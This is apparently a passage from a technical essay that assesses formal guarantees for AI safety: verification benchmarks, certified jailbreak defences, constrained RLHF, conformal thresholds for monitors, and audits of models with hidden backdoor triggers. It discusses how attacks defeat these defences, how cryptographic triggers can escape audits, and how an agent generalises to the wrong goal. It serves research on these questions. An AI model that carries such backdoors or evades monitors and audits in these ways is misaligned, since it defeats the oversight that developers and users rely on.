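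Developers have to estimate p₁ from a finite number of votes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p₁ is at least 0.99, they need 299 unanimous votes, as in the CoinRun test. The radius grows only slowly with extra votes. With σ at 0.5, even 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only 1.9 at 99.9 per cent confidence. More noise would increase the radius but also make the copies harder to classify.

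A distance of 1.16 is small for an image. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, a change of 1.16 could change one value from 0 to 1, or every value by about 0.003, which is less than the step between neighbouring levels in an ordinary digital image with 256 levels per value.

### The 2026 verification competition

The best evidence of what bound propagation can do comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Ten ran on a machine with one 24 GB graphics card. The main track had 3,373 cases from 24 benchmarks. Each case had a network, a property and a time limit. The average time limit ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark.

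The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 cases (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. Across both tracks, the competition grew from eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to eleven teams and 30 benchmarks in 2026.

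These are the winner's results on five of the 2026 benchmarks:

| Task | Kind of network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering sentences (safeNLP) | Fully connected | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Advising aircraft to avoid collisions (ACAS Xu) | Fully connected | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Classifying small images (ViT) | Transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
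| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | Convolutional, with residual connections | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Classifying photographs (VGG16) | Convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The 94 per cent figure is weak evidence about verification in general, because the people who proposed the benchmarks selected the cases. In some benchmarks, they removed cases that simple methods could already prove. In the transformer benchmark, they also removed cases with known counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of those cases, but a faulty tool that accepted everything would have got the same score. The VGG16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of its cases allow only one pixel to change.

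The language models in the research described below have seven or eight billion parameters, over 50 times as many as VGG16 and roughly 100,000 times as many as the transformers in the table. The comparison with the transformers is more relevant because language models are transformers too.

Training for robustness also lowers accuracy. One network in the competition, trained to be easy to verify, classified 83.5 per cent of small images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

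The tools' answers may be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce checkable proofs. They also note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers.

For small control systems, a region can include every state. In the cersyve benchmark, tools had to check a controller's safety certificate across an entire bounded state space of two to six dimensions. This meant checking that every state the certificate counts as safe meets the safety constraint, and that the system never leaves this set of states once it is inside. The winning tool settled all 12 cases, half of them with proofs. Nayebi's theorems require this kind of uniform guarantee, but these networks have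 at most about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs depend on a given model of how the system moves.

### Guarantees on a policy's reward

A policy acts repeatedly, so one changed action can affect everything that follows. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapted smoothing to policies that pick the action with the highest estimated value. The adversary can slightly alter what the policy observes at every step, but not the true state of the environment.

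The certificate for a single action uses the smoothing formula but replaces probabilities with estimated values rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose values range from 0 to 10, the best action has a value of 6 and the next best has a value of 5. With σ at 0.5, the radius is only 0.06. A small change to the input can easily switch the policy between actions of similar value, though the switch may also do little harm.

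A bound on total reward takes this into account. Scale the reward for a whole run to lie between 0 and 1, and let each observation change by at most ε over H steps. The simplest bound in *CROP* guarantees that the noisy policy's average reward falls by at most

(ε√H/σ) × √(2/π).

With σ at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, this is 0.16 for 100 steps and 1.6 for 10,000 steps, which is vacuous. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this bound can be loose and give two alternatives. One bounds a percentile of the reward rather than the average, and the other searches through the action changes an altered observation could cause.

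An average over runs can still conceal rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead bound a score that penalises variation:

(1/β) ln E[exp(β × total reward)], with β below zero.

Suppose a steady policy always earns 0.9, while an erratic one earns 1 on 95 per cent of runs and 0 on the others. The erratic policy has the higher average, 0.95. But with β at −5, it scores 0.58, below the steady policy's 0.9.

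To certify this score, Li and colleagues first bound how much an altered observation can change the probability of any outcome. If the changes to an observation add up to at most ε, the bound is 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. They then look for the worst distribution of runs within this bound. This is a convex optimisation problem with two unknowns, and they estimate its answer from simulated runs at 99 per cent confidence.

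The limit rises quickly with the size of the change. In the experiment with Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, σ is 0.05. A change of 0.05 then allows the probability of any outcome to shift by up to 0.38, so a crash that normally happens in 1 per cent of runs could happen in 39 per cent without violating the bound. A change of 0.25 allows a shift of up to 0.99, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

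The derivation also assumes that only the first observation changes. Li and colleagues argue that an early change affects everything after it, and they draw on earlier work that reduced a general adversary to one that uses its whole perturbation budget at the first step. In their experiments, risk-averse training usually led to better certified scores than ordinary training, especially for larger perturbations. Too much risk aversion made the policies overcautious and lowered the scores.

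These guarantees are more closely related to objectives than guarantees about labels are, because they concern how well a policy performs on a stated reward. But a policy that pursues a different objective, as in the CoinRun test, gets the same certificate if it earns the stated reward in the process.

### Filters for language models

Both methods are awkward to apply to text, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. The safeNLP benchmark instead converts each sentence into 30 numbers and verifies a small network that classifies them. One of its networks detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. For each such question, safeNLP includes variants meant to have the same meaning and uses the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them. The property to verify is that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

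The winner of the competition found a counterexample in 61 per cent of these boxes. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in a box need not correspond to any real sentence. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the boxes, where the proofs don't apply. The proofs also leave out the much larger model that converts sentences into numbers.

SmoothLLM, a defence published in 2023, applies smoothing to a whole language model. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on them and returns a response that agrees with the majority. The original certificate covered prompts containing text added to defeat the model's safety training, and assumed that such a prompt always fails once at least k characters of the added text have changed.

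Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with seven billion parameters and found it false. The success rate of these prompts fell exponentially as more characters changed, but did not reach zero. One of their fitted curves for the model Llama2 is 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of characters changed, and it never goes below 1.3 per cent. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that a prompt succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. For ε = 5 per cent, this curve gives k = 6.

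In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, the prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 are added text, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. At least six of these fall in the added text about 98 per cent of the time, so at least 93 per cent of copies should get a harmless response (0.98 × 0.95). Kumarappan and Mehrotra want the defence to work at least 95 per cent of the time and suggest using ten copies. By their formula, the vote would then go wrong about once in 50,000 times.

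However, the formula requires ε to hold for the particular prompt, while the curve is an average over many prompts. If 5 per cent of prompts always survive the changes and the others never do, the average is 5 per cent, but voting fails on those 5 per cent however many copies it uses. Kumarappan and Mehrotra caution that their curves may not apply to other models or other kinds of prompts. They also assume that the attacker can't adapt to the random changes.

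*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that hides tokens instead of changing characters. Each copy of the prompt keeps the developers' instructions and a random share of the user's tokens, and a vote among the model's responses to the copies determines whether to refuse. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to recognise unsafe requests from partial text. When copies kept 70 per cent of the user's tokens, reported accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1 per cent, against 96.5 per cent for the original model.

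The paper reports that this setting is certifiably robust to changes in about 15 tokens on average, but its proof does not support that figure. Let ρ be the chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. The changes can lower the leading answer's share of the votes by up to 1 − ρ and raise another answer's share by the same amount. The proof therefore needs a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem requires only 1 − 2ρ. When copies keep 70 per cent of the tokens, ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token, so the lead would have to be more than 140 per cent. A lead cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the proof certifies nothing in this setting. Even a single changed token appears in 70 per cent of the copies, which is enough to decide the vote.

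Under the proof's condition, keeping 30 per cent of the tokens in each copy of the prompt guarantees robustness to at most one changed token, and keeping 10 per cent guarantees it for at most six. Cheng and colleagues report that accuracy on a broad test of knowledge drops from 68 per cent when copies keep most of the tokens to 34 per cent when they keep 10 per cent. The proof compares prompts position by position, so it covers replaced tokens but not inserted or deleted ones.

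### Stable but wrong

A filter that labels every input "safe" is perfectly robust, with an infinite certified region, because its answer never changes. But it is wrong about every unsafe input. The competition's accuracy figures avoid this problem by counting only images that the network also classifies correctly. This requires someone to know the right answer at x, and that answer must remain right throughout the region.

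For a reward model, one inequality separates what a certificate provides from what it leaves open. For any input x′ in the region,

error at x′ ≤ error at x + change in the model's score + change in the true reward.

Suppose the reward model's score is off by 0.01 at x, and a verification tool proves that the score varies by at most 0.02 in the region around x. If the true reward also varies by at most 0.02 there, the model's error is at most 0.05 throughout the region, including on inputs too rare for testing to find. The tool proves only the limit on the model's score. People can judge the error at x, but how much the true reward varies depends on what they want, which no analysis of the network can determine.

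In CoinRun, the correct action changes when the coin is behind the agent. The trained agent generally kept moving right, so if robustness means keeping the same action when the input changes, it was more robust than an agent that pursued the coin.

Certified regions are also usually too small to include a moved coin. If moving it changes 150 colour values by 0.5 each, the distance is about 6.1, more than five times the radius of 1.16 in the smoothing example. The reward guarantees by Wu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues don't cover such a change at all, because they allow changes only to what the policy observes, and moving the coin changes the true state.

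The distance between two text inputs is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Translating a request into French changes nearly every token but should not change whether the model refuses. Replacing "legal" with "illegal" changes one word and may call for a different response. A certified region around a request can therefore leave out requests that mean the same thing and include some that mean the opposite.

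Covering the whole input space with small regions is infeasible for all but the smallest spaces. Even in safeNLP, where each input is 30 numbers, it would take 10³⁰ boxes, each a tenth as wide as the space in every dimension. Developers could instead compute a new certificate for each input as it arrives, but that would show only that the output is stable, not that it is correct.

### Robustness and the five assumptions

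Robustness certificates partially support the assumption that the learned objective is close to the intended one on every history. If developers have an explicit reward model or utility function, know its error at an input x, and can bound how much the true value varies nearby, a certificate gives them a uniform bound on the error around x. Bounds on average error can't provide this without enormous amounts of data. But Nayebi's theorems require the uniform bound to hold on all histories, and most histories in a long deployment will be far from any that people have checked.

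The certificates do not help establish that a model has an objective, since the filter that always gives the same answer also passes. They also do not show that a model's behaviour follows from an objective. The policies in *CROP* choose the action with the highest estimated value, but only because the researchers built them that way.

These certificates give little support for the claim that a learned objective will persist because, like average bounds, they cover one fixed model. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV, one of the tools in the competition, can also analyse small changes to the weights, which would cover a little drift. Every certificate here takes the label, reward or property as given, so none can show whether the intended objective is correctly specified.

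## Training under constraints

Average bounds and robustness certificates describe a model after training, but developers can also build a requirement into the training. They look for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep some measure of harm within a limit. If the limit were certain to hold, it might matter less what else the model had learned to pursue.

### A reward and a limit

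The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations (states), actions, the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, and a reward R. The constrained version adds a cost C for each action and a limit H on the total. With a discount factor γ, the aim is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ H.

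Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) formulate this for language models in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*. The state is the text so far and an action is the next token. There can be several costs, such as one for toxicity and one for revealing private data, each with its own limit.

In 2023 Josef Dai and others applied the idea to chatbots in a method called Safe RLHF. People compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmfulness comparisons train a cost model. The policy then maximises its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero.

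Gradient descent has no simple way to enforce a limit, so developers turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian is

L = average reward − λ (average cost − limit),

where the multiplier λ is the price of each unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Adjust the policy to increase L, with λ fixed.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η (average cost − limit)), where η is a step size.

λ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is under it, so developers don't have to guess the right penalty. But λ may never settle. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and training can reach only three policies. A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, B has 0 for both, and C has a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.5. C is the best policy within the limit. Training picks the policy with the highest L, which is 1 − 0.5λ for A, 0.5λ for B and 0.4 for C. That is A when λ is below 1 and B when λ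 is above 1, but never C. Training therefore switches back and forth between A and B. The average cost over training approaches 0.5, as required, but the final policy either breaks the limit or has a reward of 0.

Choosing between A and B by coin toss would meet the limit on average, with a reward of 0.5. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) explain in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* that earlier researchers returned randomised models for this reason. Without convexity, the best multiplier determines only an average of the costs of several near-optimal models, not the cost of any one of them.

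### From training data to new cases

A policy that meets the limit on its training data may still break it on new cases, because training selected it partly for meeting the limit on that data. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) extends PAC learning to cover this problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a model whose loss is within ε of the best achievable under the constraints and which exceeds each limit on an average by at most ε. If a constraint applies to every individual case, it must hold for all but at most a fraction ε of cases.

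Their first theorem shows that a set of models is learnable with constraints exactly when it is learnable without them. The number of examples needed from each distribution is proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the set of models can fit. Unconstrained learning needs the same number, up to a constant. With that much data, every model's average cost on the sample is close to its true average cost, so a model that meets the limit on the sample nearly meets it on new cases.

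The claim about loss needs a small correction. If the best model's true cost is exactly at the limit, its cost on the sample will exceed the limit about half the time, even with a large sample, and a learner that enforces the limit strictly will then reject it. Allowing a slack of ε/2 on the sample solves this.

For a network with a VC dimension of a billion and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives ten trillion examples, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The theorem also assumes that the learner solves the constrained problem exactly, which is rarely possible for a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore prove a version for Lagrangian training. It requires convex losses and a model that satisfies every constraint by some margin, and it adds an error to the loss that more data cannot remove. Their algorithm also has to train the model almost to the optimum before each update of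 λ. They acknowledge that the convergence guarantee no longer holds if the two updates alternate, which takes less computation and worked well in their experiments. In one experiment, which predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, a network trained without constraints changed its prediction for about 8 per cent of people when the researchers switched their recorded gender. Training with a constraint reduced this to under 1 per cent.

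Rahimi and colleagues drop the convexity requirement, but for kernel methods rather than neural networks. Under some further conditions, as the amount of data grows, the trained model comes to satisfy the constraints up to a gap that depends on the problem. The gap is zero if all models that are optimal at the best multiplier have the same cost, which A and B in the example do not. They also prove that, for model classes as flexible as theirs, no fixed number of examples is enough for every data distribution, so developers who do not know the distribution cannot tell in advance whether they have enough data.

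### Testing before release

Seldonian algorithms avoid this problem by testing the trained model and withholding it if it fails. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues took the name from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. According to an early version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Asimov's three laws of robotics had failed to control machines adequately in Seldon's universe, and his problem probably called for probabilistic constraints instead.

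The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with values above zero counting as unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
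4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

Because the test uses held-out data, Hoeffding's inequality can provide the bound. The guarantee holds however the developers trained the candidate, even if the multiplier never converged.

Thomas and colleagues tested this in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, in which a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm did not do so in any trial, and it found better policies with one to five months of data.

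The probability δ limits the chance that one run of the whole procedure releases an unsafe model, so a model that has passed may be unsafe with a probability higher than δ. If every candidate is slightly unsafe, up to a share δ of them may still pass by luck, and all of those are unsafe. Developers who respond to "no solution found" by trying again increase the chance of releasing an unsafe model. With δ at 10 per cent, that chance could reach 52 per cent over seven attempts with fresh data.

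### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply these steps to chatbots. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains separate reward and cost models, as Safe RLHF does. To choose a candidate, it uses Lagrangian training with a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

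Here τ is the limit, and K allows for the noise in each training batch and in the later test. The safety test then uses 4,000 held-out prompts. With δ at 10 per cent, the upper bound is the average cost plus 1.28 times the standard deviation divided by √4000. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5, the average must be at least 0.10 below the limit.

This bound assumes that the average cost over the test prompts follows a normal distribution. That is usually a good approximation with 4,000 prompts, but Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on this assumption "quasi-Seldonian". Hoeffding's inequality would avoid the assumption, but it requires costs to have a known range. If they ranged from −20 to 20, the margin would have to be 0.68.

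The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on preference data from BeaverTails. To check the guarantee, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 training examples, a limit of 0 and δ at 10 per cent. No run returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty successes in independent trials would be just enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, but these trials were not fully independent because the researchers resampled the training data from one dataset. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment provides no evidence that the test would catch an unsafe model.

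They also trained Llama-3.2-3B on 72,000 examples, once at each of five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. On 100 other prompts, an AI judge found HC-RLHF's answers less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. It found HC-RLHF's answers more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times.

The proof concerns the cost model's score, and it is unclear what a score of zero means. HC-RLHF trains the cost model only to predict which of two answers people will find more harmful. That prediction depends on the difference between the answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score would change no prediction but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so its training does not tie the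 limit of zero to a definite level of harm.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as training prompts. They note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, and that harmful prompts that were rare may become common.

### What "certifiable" covers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace both the cost model and the moving multiplier. Their cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. It gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, so its scale has a clearer meaning than HC-RLHF's. The policy then maximises

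average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit),

with λ fixed throughout training. Unlike the Lagrangian, this formula gives no credit for going below the limit. In the example with three policies, A scores 1 − 0.5λ, B scores 0 and C scores 0.4, so C wins whenever λ is above 1.2.

The paper's theorem states that if rewards are at most M in absolute value and λ is at least M/ε, the optimal policy's average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a reward of at least zero, but the theorem allows negative rewards. To cover them, λ must be at least 2M/ε. Suppose M is 10, the limit is 0.5 and λ is 30, one of the values the researchers tried. The corrected theorem then guarantees an average cost of at most 1.17, which is already certain because the classifier's scores never exceed 1. Reducing ε to 0.05 would require a λ of 400. In practice,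 the researchers choose λ by experiment because a high value makes answers less helpful.

"Certifiable" here describes the exact solution of an optimisation problem, and nobody can show that training has found that solution. The theorem includes no held-out test of the trained model and gives no error probability for it. HC-RLHF provides both, so it gives a stronger certificate.

The classifier also makes mistakes. Pandit and colleagues generated answers to 1,000 prompts with their trained policy, and the classifier marked 898 as safe. Human experts judged 56 of those unsafe, or about 6 per cent. On 120 new prompts designed to defeat safety training, the classifier marked 14 answers from their policy as unsafe, compared with 98 from Safe RLHF's. The difference is large, but the same classifier was used to train their policy. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their policy had a more modest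 win rate of 59 per cent for harmlessness.

### When one kind of situation always fails

Suppose 1 per cent of a chatbot's prompts ask about doses of medicine. Its answers to these are always dangerous and have a cost of 5, while all its other answers have a cost of −1. The average cost is −0.94, well below a limit of 0. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound in HC-RLHF's safety test would be about −0.93, so the chatbot would pass, and more test prompts would make passing more certain.

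Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They found it in a version of Llama-3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF, whose average cost was −6.92 even though 23 per cent of its outputs were above the limit of 0. Their remedy is to count every negative cost as zero. The medical chatbot's average then becomes 0.05, which is above the limit, and only a policy that practically never gives an unsafe answer can meet the limit. In their experiment, the change reduced the share of outputs above the limit to about 9 per cent.

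The stricter constraint is harder to certify because no finite test can show that a failure rate is exactly zero. The usual theorems about Lagrangian training also don't apply. They require some policy to have an average cost strictly below the limit, but here the limit is zero, and no average can be below zero once negative costs count as zero.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a policy's costs with that of a reference policy. The aim is stochastic dominance, which means that costs above any given level are no more likely than under the reference policy. But the training constraint adds up only the improvements. Suppose the reference policy always has a cost of 0, and a new policy has a cost of −1 on 99 per cent of prompts and 500 on the rest. The new policy scores an improvement of 0.99 on this measure, even though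 its average cost is about 4 and a limit on the average would have ruled it out.

Developers could instead set a separate limit for questions about doses. That works if someone thinks of the category and collects enough examples of it, as with the requirements in Aligned-PAC learning.

### Is a constraint easier to specify?

People sometimes prefer constraints to rewards because saying what a system must not do seems easier than saying everything it should do. The diabetes experiment supports this. Thomas and colleagues point out that users only have to recognise undesirable behaviour. They can give a run −1 if it contains such behaviour and 0 otherwise, without working out how much reward would make up for the harm. A limit such as "in at most 1 per cent of runs" also has a plain meaning, whereas the right size for a penalty depends on the rest of the reward.

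This advantage is greatest for a single, recognisable harm. "Do no harm" is much less definite, and a cost model trained on human judgements of it can be wrong in the same ways as a reward model. Thomas and colleagues tested five definitions of fairness for predicting students' grades, and the user still has to choose among them. They say their framework does not give machines human-like values or prevent behaviour the user never considered. Chua and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that developers know every safety constraint in advance. They propose learning constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour, though the examples then have to cover whatever matters.

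A constraint also replaces only part of the objective. A chatbot that refuses every request could satisfy nearly any limit on harmful answers, so the reward has to make it useful. If the constraint leaves out a kind of harm, the reward may encourage it.

### Does the policy adopt the constraint as a goal?

Chua and colleagues write that this kind of training produces a policy that "internalizes constraints against unsafe behavior". Mathematically, there is no reason to expect a constraint to do this any better than an ordinary penalty, because maximising the Lagrangian while λ is fixed is the same as maximising the single reward R − λC. The limit and the multiplier are part of the training program, and the policy need not represent either.

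The cost can therefore generalise wrongly, as the reward did in CoinRun. If every training prompt about weapons is in English, a policy that refuses to explain weapons in any language has the same training cost as one that refuses only in English. Chua and colleagues report fewer violations in a text-based navigation game after the danger zones had changed. This is some evidence that what the policy learned carries over to new situations, but a policy could avoid violations in new situations without having safety as a goal.

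A system can also meet a constraint without any change to the model. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the base model frozen and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer, so the model keeps whatever goals it had. Even a system with no goals can meet a constraint. Thomas and colleagues used a Seldonian algorithm to fit a linear formula that predicts students' grades from nine exam scores. With about 95 per cent confidence, the formula satisfies a fairness constraint that keeps the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other.

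When a limit on harm prevents a policy from earning more reward, the best policy typically causes as much harm as the limit allows. The coin toss between A and B is an example. A policy whose goal was to avoid harm would cause less if it could.

### Constraints and the five assumptions

A Seldonian safety test checks a model's average cost on held-out data. Like other bounds on an average, it does not show that the model has an objective, that this objective is close to the intended one on every history, that the model's behaviour follows from it, or that it persists. Chamon and Ribeiro's method can handle constraints on individual cases, but its guarantee still allows violations in a fraction ε of them.

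Constraints help a little with specification, because people can define a particular harm separately from everything else they want, but the certificate still doesn't show that the definition is right.

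## Statistical audits of a trained model

Tests like the Seldonian one check a finished model against a measure of harm that its developers chose in advance. An auditor often wants to know whether the model ever does anything unacceptable, which is a broader question. The simplest evidence that it doesn't is a long run of tests without a failure.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails on a share ε of cases. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). This is no more than η once n reaches

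ln(1/η) / ε.

If a model passes ln(1/η)/ε independent tests in a row, an auditor can say with confidence 1 − η that its failure rate is below ε. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes 2,996 clean tests at 95 per cent confidence and 4,606 at 99 per cent. Ruling out one in a billion at 95 per cent takes about 3 billion. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about half as many tests again, but ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. If one test fails, ruling out one in a thousand at 95 per cent confidence takes about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000.

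Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. A model that passes all of 3,000 tests could still fail nearly a million times in a billion queries. Showing that the chance of any failure in a whole deployment is below 1 per cent takes a failure-free test about 300 times as large as the deployment.

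The rule also assumes that someone recognises every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the auditor needs twice as many tests.

### Conformal risk control

Developers may accept a model that sometimes fails if a monitor catches most of the failures. Suppose the monitor gives each output a suspicion score, and the developers block every output that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer harmful outputs through but also blocks more harmless ones. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2022, uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed level of risk.

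The method needs a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. Here the loss is 1 if an output is harmful and gets through, and 0 otherwise. With n labelled outputs and a target risk α, the developers choose the highest threshold for which

(total loss on the labelled outputs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 labelled outputs and a target of 1 per cent, up to nine harmful outputs may get through. The next output is then guaranteed to have at most a 1 per cent chance of being harmful and getting through.

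The proof relies on symmetry. Adding the new output to the 999 labelled ones gives a set of 1,000, for which there is a highest threshold that lets through at most ten harmful outputs. If the order of the outputs is random, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the probability that it is one of the harmful outputs this threshold lets through is at most 1 per cent. The developers' threshold lets through at most nine harmful outputs from the 999, and therefore at most ten from the 1,000. It is at least as strict as the first threshold, so the 1 per cent limit applies to it too.

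The method works with any monitor, though a poor one will block many harmless outputs. The 1 per cent is an average over the possible sets of labelled outputs, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher risk. Like counting, the method needs a very large sample when failures are very rare. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the target can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a target of one in a billion requires about a billion labelled outputs. The symmetry no longer holds if the outputs change after the developers have set the threshold.

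### Triggers that tests rarely contain

Both guarantees assume that deployment resembles testing. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how large an audit's error can be when this assumption fails. The analysis compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs, where its expected loss is higher than the safe model's by L. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of deployment inputs. One example is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but is used by an owner in a snowy region.

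A passive auditor draws m random test inputs, sees only the outputs, and estimates the loss in deployment. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of the estimate is at least

(δL/4) (1 − ε)ᵐ.

In the proof, the two models give the same outputs on everything except triggers. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, the test contains no trigger and the record is the same for both. The auditor then has to give both the same estimate, although their true losses differ by at least δL. The two errors therefore add up to at least δL and average at least δL/2. Srivastava's proof first converts the estimate into a yes-or-no decision, which makes its bound half as large as this one.

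Suppose triggers make up one in a million test inputs and half of deployment inputs, and L is 1. After 100,000 tests, Srivastava's bound is still 11 percentage points. After three million, it drops to 0.6 points, because the tests have probably included a trigger by then. But in practice, an auditor who found a trigger would learn only that the model has one, not how often it will come up in deployment.

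Srivastava also considers an auditor who chooses each input based on earlier answers. In this case, a hash function places triggers at random, so any new input is a trigger with probability ε regardless of those answers. With m queries, the chance of finding a trigger is at most mε, and the worst-case expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). This bound is far weaker than the passive one because randomly placed triggers are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing, so the formula has ε where the passive bound has δ. In the example, the bound is about two in ten million, and an auditor who reported zero risk would be wrong by only one in a million on average.

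Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers hard to find yet common in deployment. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves when a secret function of the second part equals the first. Anyone with the right key can produce such inputs. An auditor without the key has no practical way to find one, provided that suitable functions exist and the auditor can't compute the secret function. This limits audits of a model that a saboteur may have built, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a model.

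Auditors with access to the model's internals could estimate how common triggers are in deployment by using a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations and tries to detect triggers. Such a probe correctly leaves a share α₀ of ordinary inputs unflagged and correctly flags a share α₁ of triggers. Srivastava measures its quality by γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. If the probe flags a share q of deployment inputs, triggers make up a share (q − (1 − α₀))/γ of all deployment inputs. For example, if α₀ and α₁ are both 0.9 and the probe flags 14 per cent of inputs, then 5 per cent are triggers. With this probe, about 1,200 deployment inputs are enough to estimate the share of triggers to within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence.

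Srivastava's theorem also covers the expected loss. It states that auditors can estimate it to within r, with error probability η, from

18 ln(12/η) / (γ²r²)

deployment inputs and the same number of scored test inputs. For the same probe, accuracy and confidence, that is about 62,000 of each. However, the proof contains a mistake. With this probe, its correction for false alarms is right if half the inputs are triggers, but not if triggers are rare. Almost everything the probe flags in testing is then a false alarm, so the formula returns roughly the loss on ordinary inputs and the unsafe model looks safe. The estimate of how common triggers are survives, but it requires known values of α₀ and α₁. To measure α₁, auditors need examples of triggers, which are what they were looking for.

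### Estimating failures too rare to sample

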